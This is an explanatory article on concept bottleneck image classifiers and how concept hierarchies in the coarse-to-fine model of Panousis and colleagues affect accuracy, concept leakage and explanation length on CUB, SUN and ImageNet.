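# How concept hierarchies limit the explanations of interpretable image classifiers

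## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why restrict its concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an image for a list of concepts, which are properties or categories with human-readable names, such as "webbed feet" or "bird". It then computes the class from those scores alone. An ordinary neural network turns pixels into the answer "brown pelican" through thousands of unnamed internal numbers, so someone who doubts the answer has little to inspect. With a CBM, they can see the concepts and how much each one contributed to the answer.

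In recent concept bottleneck models (CBMs), the list of concepts can run to thousands, and a list that long explains very little. One way to shorten it is a concept hierarchy, in which the coarse concepts that the model finds in an image determine which finer concepts it may use. This restriction also rules out some explanations. The easiest way to see what a hierarchy adds and removes is to compare it with the flat model, a CBM in which every concept is available for every image and every class.

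### A bird, its scores and a correction

Two research groups built classifiers of this kind in 2009, one for faces and one for animals, but networks without concepts soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and gave it its present name. The model is f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into concept scores and f turns those scores into a class. For birds, f is a single linear layer. Each class has one weight per concept, and the model multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. As an invented example, suppose the image is a photograph of a brown pelican floating at sunset.

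| Concept | Score for the photograph | Weight for "brown pelican" | Weight for "pileated woodpecker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| webbed feet | 0.2 | 2 | −2 |
| long bill | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| red crown | 0.6 | −1 | 4 |

The pelican totals 0.4 + 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.5 and the woodpecker 2.9, so the model gets the bird wrong. The list shows that "red crown" supplies 2.4 of the woodpecker's points, but this bird has no red crown, only evening light on its head. Setting the "red crown" score to zero raises the pelican's total to 3.1 and lowers the woodpecker's to 0.5, which changes the answer to "brown pelican".

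Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. In their bird experiments, a simulated expert supplied the true values for one group of related concepts at a time, such as all the wing colours, and only for parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected. Without corrections, their best concept bottleneck model for birds misclassified 19.9% of test images, against 17.5% for a comparable network without concepts. In their other task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, corrections made one model slightly worse. Its training had put very little weight on getting the concepts right.

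The bird photographs come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 images covering 200 species, with labels for 312 visual attributes. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and set each one by majority vote within a species, which produces a class-attribute table. For example, if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. Two other datasets common in this field are SUN, which has 717 scene classes and 102 attributes, and ImageNet, which in its usual version has 1,000 classes of animals and objects.

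### Concepts by the thousand

Hand labels were the expensive part of this design, and vision-language models removed the need for them. CLIP, the best known, pairs an image network with a text network. Its training places images and texts in one vector space, so that a photograph lies close to a phrase that fits it. The similarity of the two vectors can then serve as the concept score. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2024), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the resulting classifier in two lines:

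S = cosine similarity between each image and each concept text

Y = SWᵀ

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. S has a row for every image and a column for every concept, W has one weight for each class-concept pair, and Y holds the class totals. Training adjusts W, usually with both CLIP networks frozen. Adding a concept only requires typing a phrase.

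In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 instead of people to write the concepts. For each class, they asked it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to class names or to each other, and concepts that CLIP hardly found in the training images or that the model could not learn to score well. For ImageNet, 4,505 concepts remained, and the classifier reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the underlying network.

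That gap has since closed. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o example photographs along with the class name, so that it would propose concepts that would be visible in a photograph. They compared nine CBMs on eleven datasets, using the same CLIP image network. On ImageNet, the CBMs' accuracy ranged from 57.0% to 74.0%, while a linear classifier applied directly to the image vectors, without concepts, reached 72.6%. On CUB, the CBMs ranged from 58.6% to 70.1%, and the linear classifier reached 67.4%. The best flat models therefore lose no accuracy by using concepts, at least compared with this baseline. However, accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts are responsible for the predictions.

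### A list nobody can read

Some methods give each bird species its own 50 phrases, for a total of 10,000 on CUB. Yan, Wang and colleagues (*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, 2023) point out that nobody can realistically check thousands of attributes by hand to understand a decision.

When a model uses many concepts per class, the usual solution is to show the user only the top few. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, tested whether those few determine the prediction. For several CBMs trained on CUB, they kept the five largest weights of each class, deleted the rest, and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 49% for the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, 81% for LaBo, which uses 50 phrases per class, and 98% for the method of Yan and colleagues. A short list cut from a long one can therefore look like an explanation while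 omitting most of what determined the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues' own model, which trains with about five concepts per class from the start, changed 0.12% of its predictions.

### Leakage, and why random words work

A long list of concepts also has a less visible problem called leakage, in which information about the class reaches the prediction through the concept scores without being part of what the concepts mean. Suppose a model tends to score "long bill" at 0.81 for one species and 0.84 for another. Both scores mean that the bill is long, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. Leakage also makes interventions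 unreliable, because a person who replaces the bill score with its true value unknowingly changes the species information hidden in it.

Yan and colleagues replaced the GPT-3 attributes for CUB with random strings of one to five English words. The classifier was as accurate with 512 random strings as with 512 real attributes, and it lost little accuracy with 256. Accuracy fell sharply only with small sets, such as 64.

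The explanation is geometric. Each concept score measures how far the image vector extends along one text vector. On a flat sheet of paper, measurements along any two non-parallel directions fix the position of a point, whatever the directions are called. Similarly, 512 independent measurements fix a point in the 512-dimensional space of the CLIP version used in this experiment. Yan and colleagues conjecture that random texts give nearly perpendicular directions, so 512 of them preserve almost everything in the image vector. The final layer can then classify as if there were no bottleneck. Results for phrases that differ only in colour, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", fit this account. These phrases point in similar directions, and large sets of them did worse than random words, though small sets, where meaning matters more, did better.

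Srivastava and colleagues turned the observation into a theorem. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the image vector, with weights w, and try to imitate it using k random concept directions. The expected squared error E(k) obeys

E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ is the largest variance of the image vectors along any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero at the embedding dimension. In practice the number can be smaller. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that image vectors tend to occupy a region with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. If that region is a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random directions are enough to recover every vector exactly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes,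 they found that CBMs with real concepts did only marginally better than random directions in equal number.

None of this proves that a given model ignores the meaning of its concepts, only that high accuracy cannot rule it out. Measuring leakage directly takes more work. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a learned score reveals about the class with how much the true concept reveals:

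CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the model's score for it, and y is the class. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. A positive value means that the score contains more information about the class than the concept can account for. A companion measure does the same for pairs of concepts.

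The class measure correlates with the accuracy a model loses under intervention, when true concepts replace the model's scores. The correlation was 0.72 across CBMs trained on CUB, but only 0.49 on a dataset of skin lesions. Differences in this loss may not show up in ordinary test scores at all. Two models trained on images of simple 3D shapes both predicted concepts and classes almost perfectly, but supplying the true concepts lowered one model's accuracy by 67 percentage points and did not lower the other's.

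CTL requires true labels for every concept, which a list of several thousand machine-written phrases lacks. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information-theoretic measure and tests it mainly on synthetic data. It reports that the number of concept dimensions strongly affects leakage, and that the choice of estimator affects how stable the measurement is.

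On CUB, which has human concept labels, concept models are much more accurate than classifiers trained on those labels alone. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers using only the human attribute labels of each photograph. The best identified 37.5% of the birds, while widely used concept models report over 70%. The 37.5% is a rough reference point rather than a ceiling, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and yes-or-no labels miss gradations that a network can detect. Other tests also suggest that concept models use information beyond the named concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues limited the concept scorer to patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores dropped from 72% to 43%. Even then, a model trained on the usual class-level labels scored many body,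 wing and tail concepts from the bird's head, which helps identify the species but doesn't show those parts.

### Using fewer concepts without a hierarchy

Both problems are reasons to use fewer concepts in each prediction. The simplest way is to shrink the pool of concepts. Yan and colleagues searched for a compact set and reached 60% accuracy on CUB with 32 attributes, compared with 65% with 312. But the same 32 attributes then have to distinguish all 200 species, and the prediction for each species still uses all of them.

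Sparse weights leave the pool large and limit what each class may take from it. During training a penalty pushes most entries of W to exactly zero, and Oikarinen and colleagues tuned theirs to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. To compare models on this scale, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts a model uses to predict a class:

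NEC = (number of non-zero weights in W) / (number of classes)

A classifier with 200 classes and 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5. At that level, with a CLIP image network, random concept directions reached 25% accuracy on CUB and Srivastava and colleagues' model reached 60%, so a tight limit on NEC can separate meaningful concepts from arbitrary ones. In the same tests with a ResNet-18 as the image network, however, random directions reached 69% at an NEC of 5, well above the label-free model's 54%. The ResNet-18 had presumably already learned the 200 species, so five well-chosen random mixtures of its outputs could contain much of the information needed to identify a bird.

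NEC is an average per class, so a model with a low NEC can still use many concepts in total. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports an ImageNet classifier with an NEC of 5 that uses 2,343 different concepts. The same paper proposes counting the concepts that contribute to individual decisions, since a non-zero weight matters little when the concept's score is near zero. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead reports the total number of concepts selected. Zhao and colleagues object that controlling NEC requires changing the training, and they prefer to divide accuracy by a penalty that grows with the total number of concepts. These measures can rank the same two models differently.

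A sparse W fixes one list per class. Every pelican gets the same candidates, including "webbed feet" when the feet are under water. On-off choices per image are more flexible. Panousis and colleagues add a mask Z of zeros and ones, with one entry for each image and concept, and compute

Y = (Z · S)Wᵀ

where the dot multiplies entry by entry. A concept with a zero drops out for that image only, and those that remain are the active concepts. Two photographs of the same species can then have different explanations. The model computes the mask from the image, however, so the pattern of zeros and ones is one more channel through which class information can leak.

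Neither remedy uses knowledge of how concepts relate to one another. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes a flat model that recognises cats partly through "body paint" and "doors", which are vehicle concepts. A person who saw an animal would rule these out, but sparsity removes them only if the penalty happens to favour other concepts.

### Three relations called "hierarchy"

A hierarchy supplies that missing knowledge by placing low-level concepts under high-level ones. But researchers use "hierarchy" for three different relations, and a restriction means something different under each.

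The class-to-attribute relation places "white fur" under "Arctic fox". Panousis and colleagues give ImageNet class names as examples of high-level concepts and describe each one with its own attributes. This relation allows exceptions and overlaps. For example, an Arctic fox is brown in summer, and many other animals have white fur.

The relation from category to subcategory places "gull" under "bird". *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes obtaining this relation by having GPT-4 group a dataset's class names into broader categories. GPT-4 then lists features for each level separately. Wang and Paschke also arrange classes in a tree, but derive it from the similarity of CLIP image vectors. A true category relation has no exceptions. Every gull is a bird, so a model can safely discard "gull" if an image contains no bird. Discarding "white fur" because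 the model found no Arctic fox is less safe, since other animals also have white fur.

The relation between the whole image and its regions concerns which parts of the image the model uses. CLIP learned to match texts with entire pictures, so it can miss small details. Panousis and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which an elephant in the picture raises the score for "tusks" whether or not any tusks are visible. They therefore compare coarse concepts with the whole image and fine concepts with separate patches. "Tusks" is not part of the meaning of "elephant" in the way that a patch is part of a photograph, and one relation does not guarantee the other. Their coarse-to-fine model still joins them, so that a concept found in the whole image determines which attributes the model may look for in the patches.

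## How does a high-level concept switch low-level concepts on and off?

The Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Model (CF-CBM) of Panousis and colleagues applies one concept bottleneck model with high-level concepts to the whole image and another with low-level concepts to its patches. A table records which low-level concepts belong under which high-level ones. The model can use "webbed feet" for a patch only if the table lists it under at least one high-level concept that is active for the image.

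In all their experiments, Panousis and colleagues use the class names as the high-level concepts. On CUB, the high level measures how well a photograph fits each of 200 species names, such as "brown pelican" and "pileated woodpecker", which is already close to identifying the bird. The low level uses the 312 visual attributes. Each level has its own class weights and makes its own prediction, so the two predictions for a photograph can differ.

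### The image and its sixteen patches

Without switches, the high level is the flat model Y = SWᵀ from the previous section, with class names as its concepts. Its scores are S_H, its class weights are W_H and its class totals are Y_H.

For the low level, Panousis and colleagues divide each image into 16 patches that do not overlap. They enlarge each patch to CLIP's usual input size and treat it as an image in its own right. Each patch p gets a similarity score for every attribute, and the class weights W_L turn these scores into class totals. For each class, the model then keeps the highest total that any patch achieved:

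Y_L = max over p of (S_L,p W_Lᵀ)

Suppose, in an invented example, that the patch with the head gives "kingfisher" 2.0 and "gull" 1.1, while the patch with the belly gives them 0.9 and 1.6. Each class keeps its highest total, so "kingfisher" gets 2.0, "gull" gets 1.6, and the prediction is "kingfisher". The classifier never adds totals from different patches, so a bill and feet can jointly support a class only if a single patch contains both. This restriction lets a person trace each class total to one place in the photograph.

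### A switch for every concept

CF-CBM shortens the list for each image with the on-off mask described in the previous section, which has one switch for each pair of image and concept. The mask comes from an earlier flat model, presented in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023).

A stored list of switches would be useless for new photographs, so the model computes them. For each concept it learns a vector v, multiplies it with the image's CLIP vector e, and turns the result into a probability:

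p = σ(v · e), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

In the definition of σ, e is the constant 2.718. The concept is on with probability 0.88 if v · e is 2, and with probability 0.05 if v · e is −3. The switch is a Bernoulli variable, a single draw that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

CLIP similarity is a weak basis for choosing which concepts to switch on, because the similarities vary little. On CUB, almost nine tenths of the similarities between patches and attributes that Panousis and colleagues counted fall between 0.20 and 0.25. A learned switch can remove a concept that CLIP scored too high. But as Panousis and colleagues point out, it cannot recover a concept that is in the picture if CLIP gives it zero similarity, because an open switch only multiplies that similarity by one.

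The vector v makes the model harder to interpret, however, because it is a set of free parameters with no built-in connection to the text of the concept. The only justification for labelling a switch "gull" is what it controls, and training does not require that switch to be on when the picture shows a gull.

Switches alone also leave long lists of active concepts. In one ImageNet example from the 2023 model, about 217 of 4,505 concepts remained active for a single photograph, which is under 5% of the pool but still far more than anyone would read.

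CF-CBM puts switches on both levels. Z_H contains one switch per class name for the whole image, and Z_L one switch per attribute for each patch:

Y_H = (Z_H · S_H) W_Hᵀ

Y_L = max over p of ((Z_L,p · S_L,p) W_Lᵀ)

At this point the levels are still independent, and a patch could switch on "tusks" whatever the high level had found.

### Linking the levels

Panousis and colleagues give two versions of the link. In the general version, each of the H high-level concepts has its own list of L attributes, and every patch has a switch for each pair of high-level concept and attribute. ImageNet has 1,000 class names with 20 attributes each, which makes 20,000 switches per patch and 320,000 per image. The combined mask for patch p is

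Z_p ∝ Σ_h Z_H,h · Z_L,p,h

where the sum runs over the high-level concepts h, and Z_L,p,h is the row of L switches that patch p has for the attributes of h. If "elephant" is off, Z_H,h is zero for the elephant and its whole row disappears. If "elephant" is on, the row passes through unchanged, and the patch's own switches decide whether "tusks" is active.

The formula is imprecise in two ways. The paper describes the result as a row of zeros and ones, but its entries can exceed one when several concepts are active. The sum also combines attributes that share a position in different classes' lists, which makes sense only if each position stands for the same attribute in every list.

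The other version avoids the second problem. It is meant for attributes that several high-level concepts share, as "white belly" belongs to many birds, and it keeps one common list of attributes. The class-attribute table B contains a one where an attribute characterises a high-level concept and a zero elsewhere. The mask becomes

Z ∝ (Z_H Bᵀ) · Z_L

For each attribute, Z_H Bᵀ gives the number of active high-level concepts that have it. The model divides this number by H, the total number of high-level concepts, active or not. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023) write the factor 1/H explicitly in *Hierarchical Concept Discovery Models*, an earlier version of the paper. Multiplying by Z_L then removes any attribute the patch did not select.

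Take an invented world with three birds and five attributes:

| | white belly | webbed feet | long bill | crest | brown streaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gull | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kingfisher | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sparrow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Active birds with the attribute, divided by 3** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Switches of one patch** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Mask for the patch** | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

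For this photograph, "gull" and "kingfisher" are active and "sparrow" is inactive. White belly belongs to both active birds and gets 2/3. Long bill belongs only to the kingfisher and gets 1/3. Webbed feet and crest were permitted, but the patch did not select them. The patch did select brown streaks, but they are switched off because only the sparrow has them in the table.

The mask switches some attributes off and changes the relative weights of the others. Suppose CLIP gave the patch 0.25 for white belly, 0.24 for long bill and 0.28 for brown streaks. After masking, the scores are 0.17, 0.08 and 0. Brown streaks, the best match, no longer counts, and white belly counts about twice as much as long bill, although CLIP scored them almost equally. That difference comes from the number of active birds that share each attribute, not from how clearly the patch shows it.

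Dividing by H does not change this ratio, since it shrinks every entry equally, and larger class weights can compensate for the shrinkage. The counts vary from image to image, so fixed weights cannot fully undo their effect. The counts favour attributes that many of the candidate classes share, which are usually the least helpful for telling those classes apart. They also pass information about the high-level result into the low-level scores, so a low-level total can reflect which class names were active as well as what the patch contains.

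The model computes Z_H once from the whole image, so the high-level part of the mask is the same for all 16 patches. A photograph with a gull on the left and a sparrow on the right has a single list of permitted low-level concepts. If both "gull" and "sparrow" are active, the list permits brown streaks in the gull's patches too, and only those patches' own switches can turn them off.

### Training both levels together

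Training leaves CLIP unchanged. It adjusts two sets of class weights and two sets of switch vectors, one of each per level. Since CLIP's vectors can be computed once in advance, 1,000 passes through the CUB training images take about ten minutes on one graphics card. Written as a quantity to minimise, the objective is

loss = CE(Y_H) + CE(Y_L) + β [KL(Z_H) + Σ_p KL(Z_L,p)]

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Each level has its own CE term, so each must learn to identify the class. On CUB, guessing evenly among the 200 species would give a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3, at each level.

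The KL terms encourage sparsity. Panousis and colleagues begin with a prior, an assumption made before seeing any image, that every concept is on with probability α = 0.0001. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a computed probability p departs from it:

KL = p ln(p/α) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − α))

For a switch that is always on, this comes to 9.2. The factor β is also 0.0001, so each switch left on adds 0.0009 to the loss. But a CUB photograph has 16 × 312 = 4,992 low-level switches, and leaving them all on would add about 4.6, nearly as much as the loss from guessing the species blindly. Training therefore tends to keep a concept on only where it lowers the classification loss by more than its switch adds.

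The training signal consists of class labels and a preference for few concepts, and information about attributes comes only from the table B. No term in the loss measures whether an active concept is visible in the picture. If "long bill" helps to identify kingfishers in patches that show no bill, the objective rewards switching it on there.

On-off draws also pose a technical problem. Neural networks learn by making small changes that reduce the loss, but a small change in p usually leaves a draw of 0 or 1 exactly as it was. The loss then gives no indication of which way to adjust the switch vectors. Panousis and colleagues use a standard remedy, the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which replaces the draw during training with a number between 0 and 1:

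ẑ = σ((ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(U/(1 − U))) / 0.1)

U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each time. With p = 0.5 and U = 0.6, ẑ is 0.98, and with U = 0.4 it is 0.02. The result is almost a yes or a no, but it changes smoothly with p. The 0.1 is called the temperature, and higher values would give more results in the middle. (The paper has ln p where this formula has the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Taken literally, that would leave even a concept with p = 1 off half the time, so the odds are probably what is meant.)

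When the model classifies a photograph, information flows only from the high level to the low level. During training it also flows upwards, because the low-level mask contains Z_H and errors at the low level therefore change the high-level switches. The model can learn to switch on "kingfisher" for photographs without a kingfisher because doing so makes "long bill" available at the low level. Panousis and colleagues suggest that the high level may activate more concepts for this reason. An active class name therefore doesn't always mean that the class might be in the picture.

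### From probabilities to a fixed explanation

If the switches stayed random after training, two runs on the same photograph could produce different explanations. Averaging many samples would be one solution. Panousis and colleagues instead use the probability p directly and count a concept as active when p is greater than 0.05, so every image has one fixed set of active concepts.

During training, a concept with a probability of 0.06 is off in about 94 of 100 draws. In use, the threshold of 0.05 turns it fully on, just like a concept with a probability of 0.99. Its low probability also makes its sparsity penalty roughly 28 times smaller than that of a switch that is always on. Panousis and colleagues report no significant change with even lower thresholds. They avoided higher ones because these would discard concepts that still had a significant probability of being active. "Active" in a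 CF-CBM explanation thus means something weaker than "probably relevant", and a person who wants to know how firmly the model selected a concept also needs its probability.

### Where the hierarchies came from

The link is only as good as the table behind it, and the three datasets have tables of quite different origins.

| Dataset | High-level concepts | Low-level concepts | What connects them |
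|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 species names | 312 attributes | people's labels of photographs, summarised by species |
| SUN | 717 scene names | 102 attributes | people's labels of photographs, summarised by scene class |
| ImageNet | 1,000 class names | 20 phrases per class | the class about which GPT-3 wrote the phrase |

Wah, Branson and colleagues chose the attributes for CUB with the help of an online tool for identifying birds, as described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. The attributes form 28 groups, such as belly colour with its 15 options, and nearly all concern the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. Crowd workers then labelled the attributes in every photograph. The dataset also sorts its species by order, family and genus, a true category hierarchy that CF-CBM does not use. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* notes that CF-CBM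 has no hierarchy among its class labels, so there is no "bird" label above "gull" and "sparrow".

Hays Lab's *SUN Attribute Database* (2011) covers materials, surfaces, lighting, the layout of a space and what people can do there. Three workers labelled each of its 14,340 images. There are only about 20 images for each of the 717 classes, so a few unusual photographs can affect an entry in the table.

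Panousis and colleagues stress that their method can build B from the names of the concepts alone, without human labels. In their example, "cat" gets a one for fur, paws and tail and a zero for bricks and eggs, so an active "cat" does not allow "eggs". An active "hen" could still allow "eggs", since an attribute needs only one active concept that has it. For CUB and SUN, however, they derived B from human labels. The tests of whether CF-CBM picks the right attributes use labels from the same datasets, which gives it an advantage over a flat model that never received B.

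ImageNet had no such labels, so Panousis and colleagues drew 20 phrases per class at random from the collection behind LaBo, the model from the previous section with 50 phrases per class. To build this collection, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 for 500 sentences about each class, with prompts such as one asking what an axolotl looks like (*Language in a Bottle*). A smaller language model split the sentences into short phrases, and a text search removed the class names. A phrase belongs to a class because GPT-3 wrote it in reply to a question about that class.

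People who rated LaBo's concepts found them largely factual and visual, but the procedure can produce phrases that are wrong or not visual. When Yang and colleagues first asked GPT-3 about the bird-of-paradise flower, it described birds, so they had to adjust the prompt. The 20 phrases for the Sussex spaniel, which Panousis and colleagues print in full, include its life expectancy, weight and qualities as a companion. When "Sussex spaniel" is active, the life-expectancy phrase is available to every patch of a photograph, although no patch can show how long a dog will live.

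On CUB, a zero in the table reflects what people recorded when they looked at photographs of the species, but on ImageNet it may mean only that the random draw missed the phrase. For example, "white fur" could be listed under the Arctic fox but not under a white dog, and the model would then treat the dog as having no white fur.

### Whole first or parts first?

CF-CBM works from the top down, from the whole image to its parts. In an appendix, Panousis and colleagues compare this with a bottom-up model, which would first analyse shapes and textures and then use them to identify the whole. They think people do both. Someone who sees a dog has already taken in many small cues without noticing. Once aware of the dog, they use that knowledge to interpret details, such as whether a soft texture is fur or feathers. Panousis and colleagues argue that the downward step, which they built into the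 model, is the more conscious of the two. They add that no single order is right for interpretability.

The comparison with human perception is a weak argument on its own, because an explanation can follow the human order and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The fur and feathers example is a better argument, because a patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph often lacks the context needed to identify a texture. The whole image supplies that context, and the mask applies it by removing "feathers" when only mammal concepts are active.

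This design is in some tension with the paper's criticism of flat models that infer hidden tusks from an elephant. CF-CBM also goes from "elephant" to "tusks", but the mask only permits "tusks", which must still be selected at the patch level. This removes one route to the error, though the error remains possible because the patch-level switch was trained on class labels, not on examples of visible tusks.

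A bottom-up model would avoid a different problem. In the three-bird example, the patch with brown streaks contained evidence for a sparrow, but this evidence could not change which birds were active. Information does flow upward during training, but it shapes the switches in general and cannot correct them for a new photograph.

Top-down masking also requires someone to supply the hierarchy beforehand. Panousis and colleagues say that they assume a known relation between the concepts, and that the attributes may have a hidden hierarchy that their concept sets miss. As future work, they propose a bottom-up method that would discover such structure. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) identifies CF-CBM's manually specified structure as the main difference from its own approach, in which a hierarchy emerges during training. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik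 (2026) raise a related objection to another family of concept models, which can represent concepts at several levels of detail only after people have labelled them at those levels.

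## What did the switch do to accuracy and to the chosen concepts?

Panousis and colleagues tested CF-CBM on CUB, SUN and ImageNet. To isolate the effect of the hierarchy, they compared two versions of the low level. In the unlinked version, every high-level concept counts as active, so the model can select any attribute for each patch. In the linked version, the active high-level concepts limit which attributes it can select. Linking raised the low level's accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points and cut the share of active attributes by at least 40%.

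| Accuracy (share of concepts active) | CUB | SUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low level, unlinked | 59.62% (58%) | 42.30% (67%) | 58.20% (25.6%) |
| Low level, linked | 73.20% (29.8%) | 57.10% (28.33%) | 78.45% (15%) |
| High level, unlinked | 78.90% (19%) | 64.55% (13%) | 76.55% (14%) |
| High level, linked | 79.50% (50%) | 64.00% (47.58%) | 77.40% (27.2%) |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's patch vectors | 47.80% | 46.00% | 62.85% |
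| Linear classifier on CLIP's whole-image vector | 81.90% | 65.80% | 79.40% |

After the switch, the high level's accuracy barely changed, but it uses two to four times as many concepts. It is still more accurate than the linked low level by six or seven points on CUB and SUN, so someone who only wants to know the class doesn't need the patches. On ImageNet, the linked low level is ahead by one point. Both levels are less accurate than a plain linear classifier on the whole-image vector on all three datasets.

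The jump on CUB is consistent across training runs. Panousis and colleagues trained the linked model ten times with different random seeds, and the low level's accuracy averaged 73.60% with a standard deviation of 0.22. They also report beating the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, which reached 74.59% on CUB. But they copied its results from the original paper, which used different image networks, so the comparison provides little evidence about the hierarchy.

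### How many concepts remain

Percentages make the lists look shorter than they are, so the results below give the approximate number of active concepts, calculated by multiplying each share by the size of its pool. These numbers are not published figures.

| Unlinked → linked | Active class names | Active attributes | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 38 → 100 of 200 | 181 → 93 of 312 | 219 → 193 |
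| SUN | 93 → 341 of 717 | 68 → 29 of 102 | 161 → 370 |
| ImageNet | 140 → 272 of 1,000 | 5,120 → 3,000 of 20,000 | 5,260 → 3,272 |

On SUN, the link more than doubled the total. It removed about 40 attributes and added about 250 scene names.

The attribute counts probably describe a single patch. Panousis and colleagues define the measure in their slides as the average percentage of activated concepts, and each patch has its own switches. If they averaged over patches, a CUB photograph has about 16 × 93 = 1,488 active patch-attribute pairs, and an ImageNet photograph has about 48,000. One histogram in the paper's appendix counts patch by patch. It covers 79.6 million pairs for CUB, nearly three times as many as the 5,794 test photographs would give with 16 patches each, so it may come from a finer grid.

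For ImageNet, the hierarchy permits about 5,440 of the 20,000 entries, from 272 active names with 20 phrases each. The patch's own switches then reduce these to about 3,000. An unlinked patch, which doesn't use the hierarchy, kept about 5,120, so the hierarchy alone is no stricter than the patch switches alone. Applying both shortens the list, but 3,000 phrases are still far too many to read.

On CUB, the hierarchy rules out even less. An attribute stays available if any active species has it, and about half of all species are active. If the active half were random, an attribute shared by five species would disappear from only about one photograph in 32. The active species probably resemble one another, which would make the restriction tighter. Even so, the hierarchy can remove little besides rare attributes, so much of the fall from 181 to 93 must come from the patch switches, whose settings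 changed when the model was trained with the levels linked.

### Agreement with the annotators

CUB and SUN have human labels, so Panousis and colleagues could check whether the active attributes were correct. They compared them with two sets of labels, one listing the attributes people had marked in the individual photograph and the other listing the attributes typical of its class. Their main measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes that are both active and labelled by the number that are active, labelled or both.

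| Jaccard index | CUB, per photograph | SUN, per photograph | CUB, per class | SUN, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model on the whole image | 9.5% | 15.7% | 17.2% | 26.0% |
| Low level, unlinked | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.6% | 26.7% |
| Low level, linked | 17.6% | 16.8% | 32.5% | 28.2% |

Measured per photograph, the link added 7.2 points on CUB and 1.8 on SUN. The ten repeated runs used only CUB and measured accuracy and the share of active concepts, but not the Jaccard index. The gain on SUN could therefore be within the normal variation between runs.

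The paper also reports matching accuracy, the share of all attributes on which model and annotator agree. On CUB this rose from 17.65% to 81.00% per photograph. The increase may overstate the improvement, because matching accuracy also counts every attribute that both leave out, and annotators leave out most of them. Panousis and colleagues warn that a model can score very well by calling most concepts irrelevant.

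Taken together, the two measures show roughly what happened. An accuracy of 81% means that model and annotator disagree on 19% of the 312 attributes, or about 59. If m attributes are both active and labelled, the Jaccard index is m/(m + 59), and setting this to 0.176 gives m ≈ 13. The same calculation for the unlinked model gives 257 disagreements and 30 matches. Those numbers fit a model that keeps nearly everything switched on, for photographs with a little over 30 labelled attributes each. Assuming 32 labels, and treating the averages as one typical photograph, the lists look like this:

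| CUB, typical photograph | Active | Active and labelled | Active but not labelled | Labelled but inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low level, unlinked | about 285 | 30 | 255 | 2 |
| Low level, linked | about 53 | 13 | 40 | 19 |

The link removed about 215 attributes that the annotator had not marked, along with 17 that the annotator had. An active attribute is now more than twice as likely to be one the annotator marked, but the explanation omits about three fifths of the marked attributes. By Jaccard index, the unlinked model did no better than a list of all 312 attributes, which would score about 10%. An empty list would have a matching accuracy of about 90%, well above CF-CBM's 81%.

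On SUN, the same method gives 14 matches and 81 disagreements without the link, and 10 matches and 51 disagreements with it. Naming all 102 attributes would score at least 14%, so the linked model's 16.8% is a small improvement over that.

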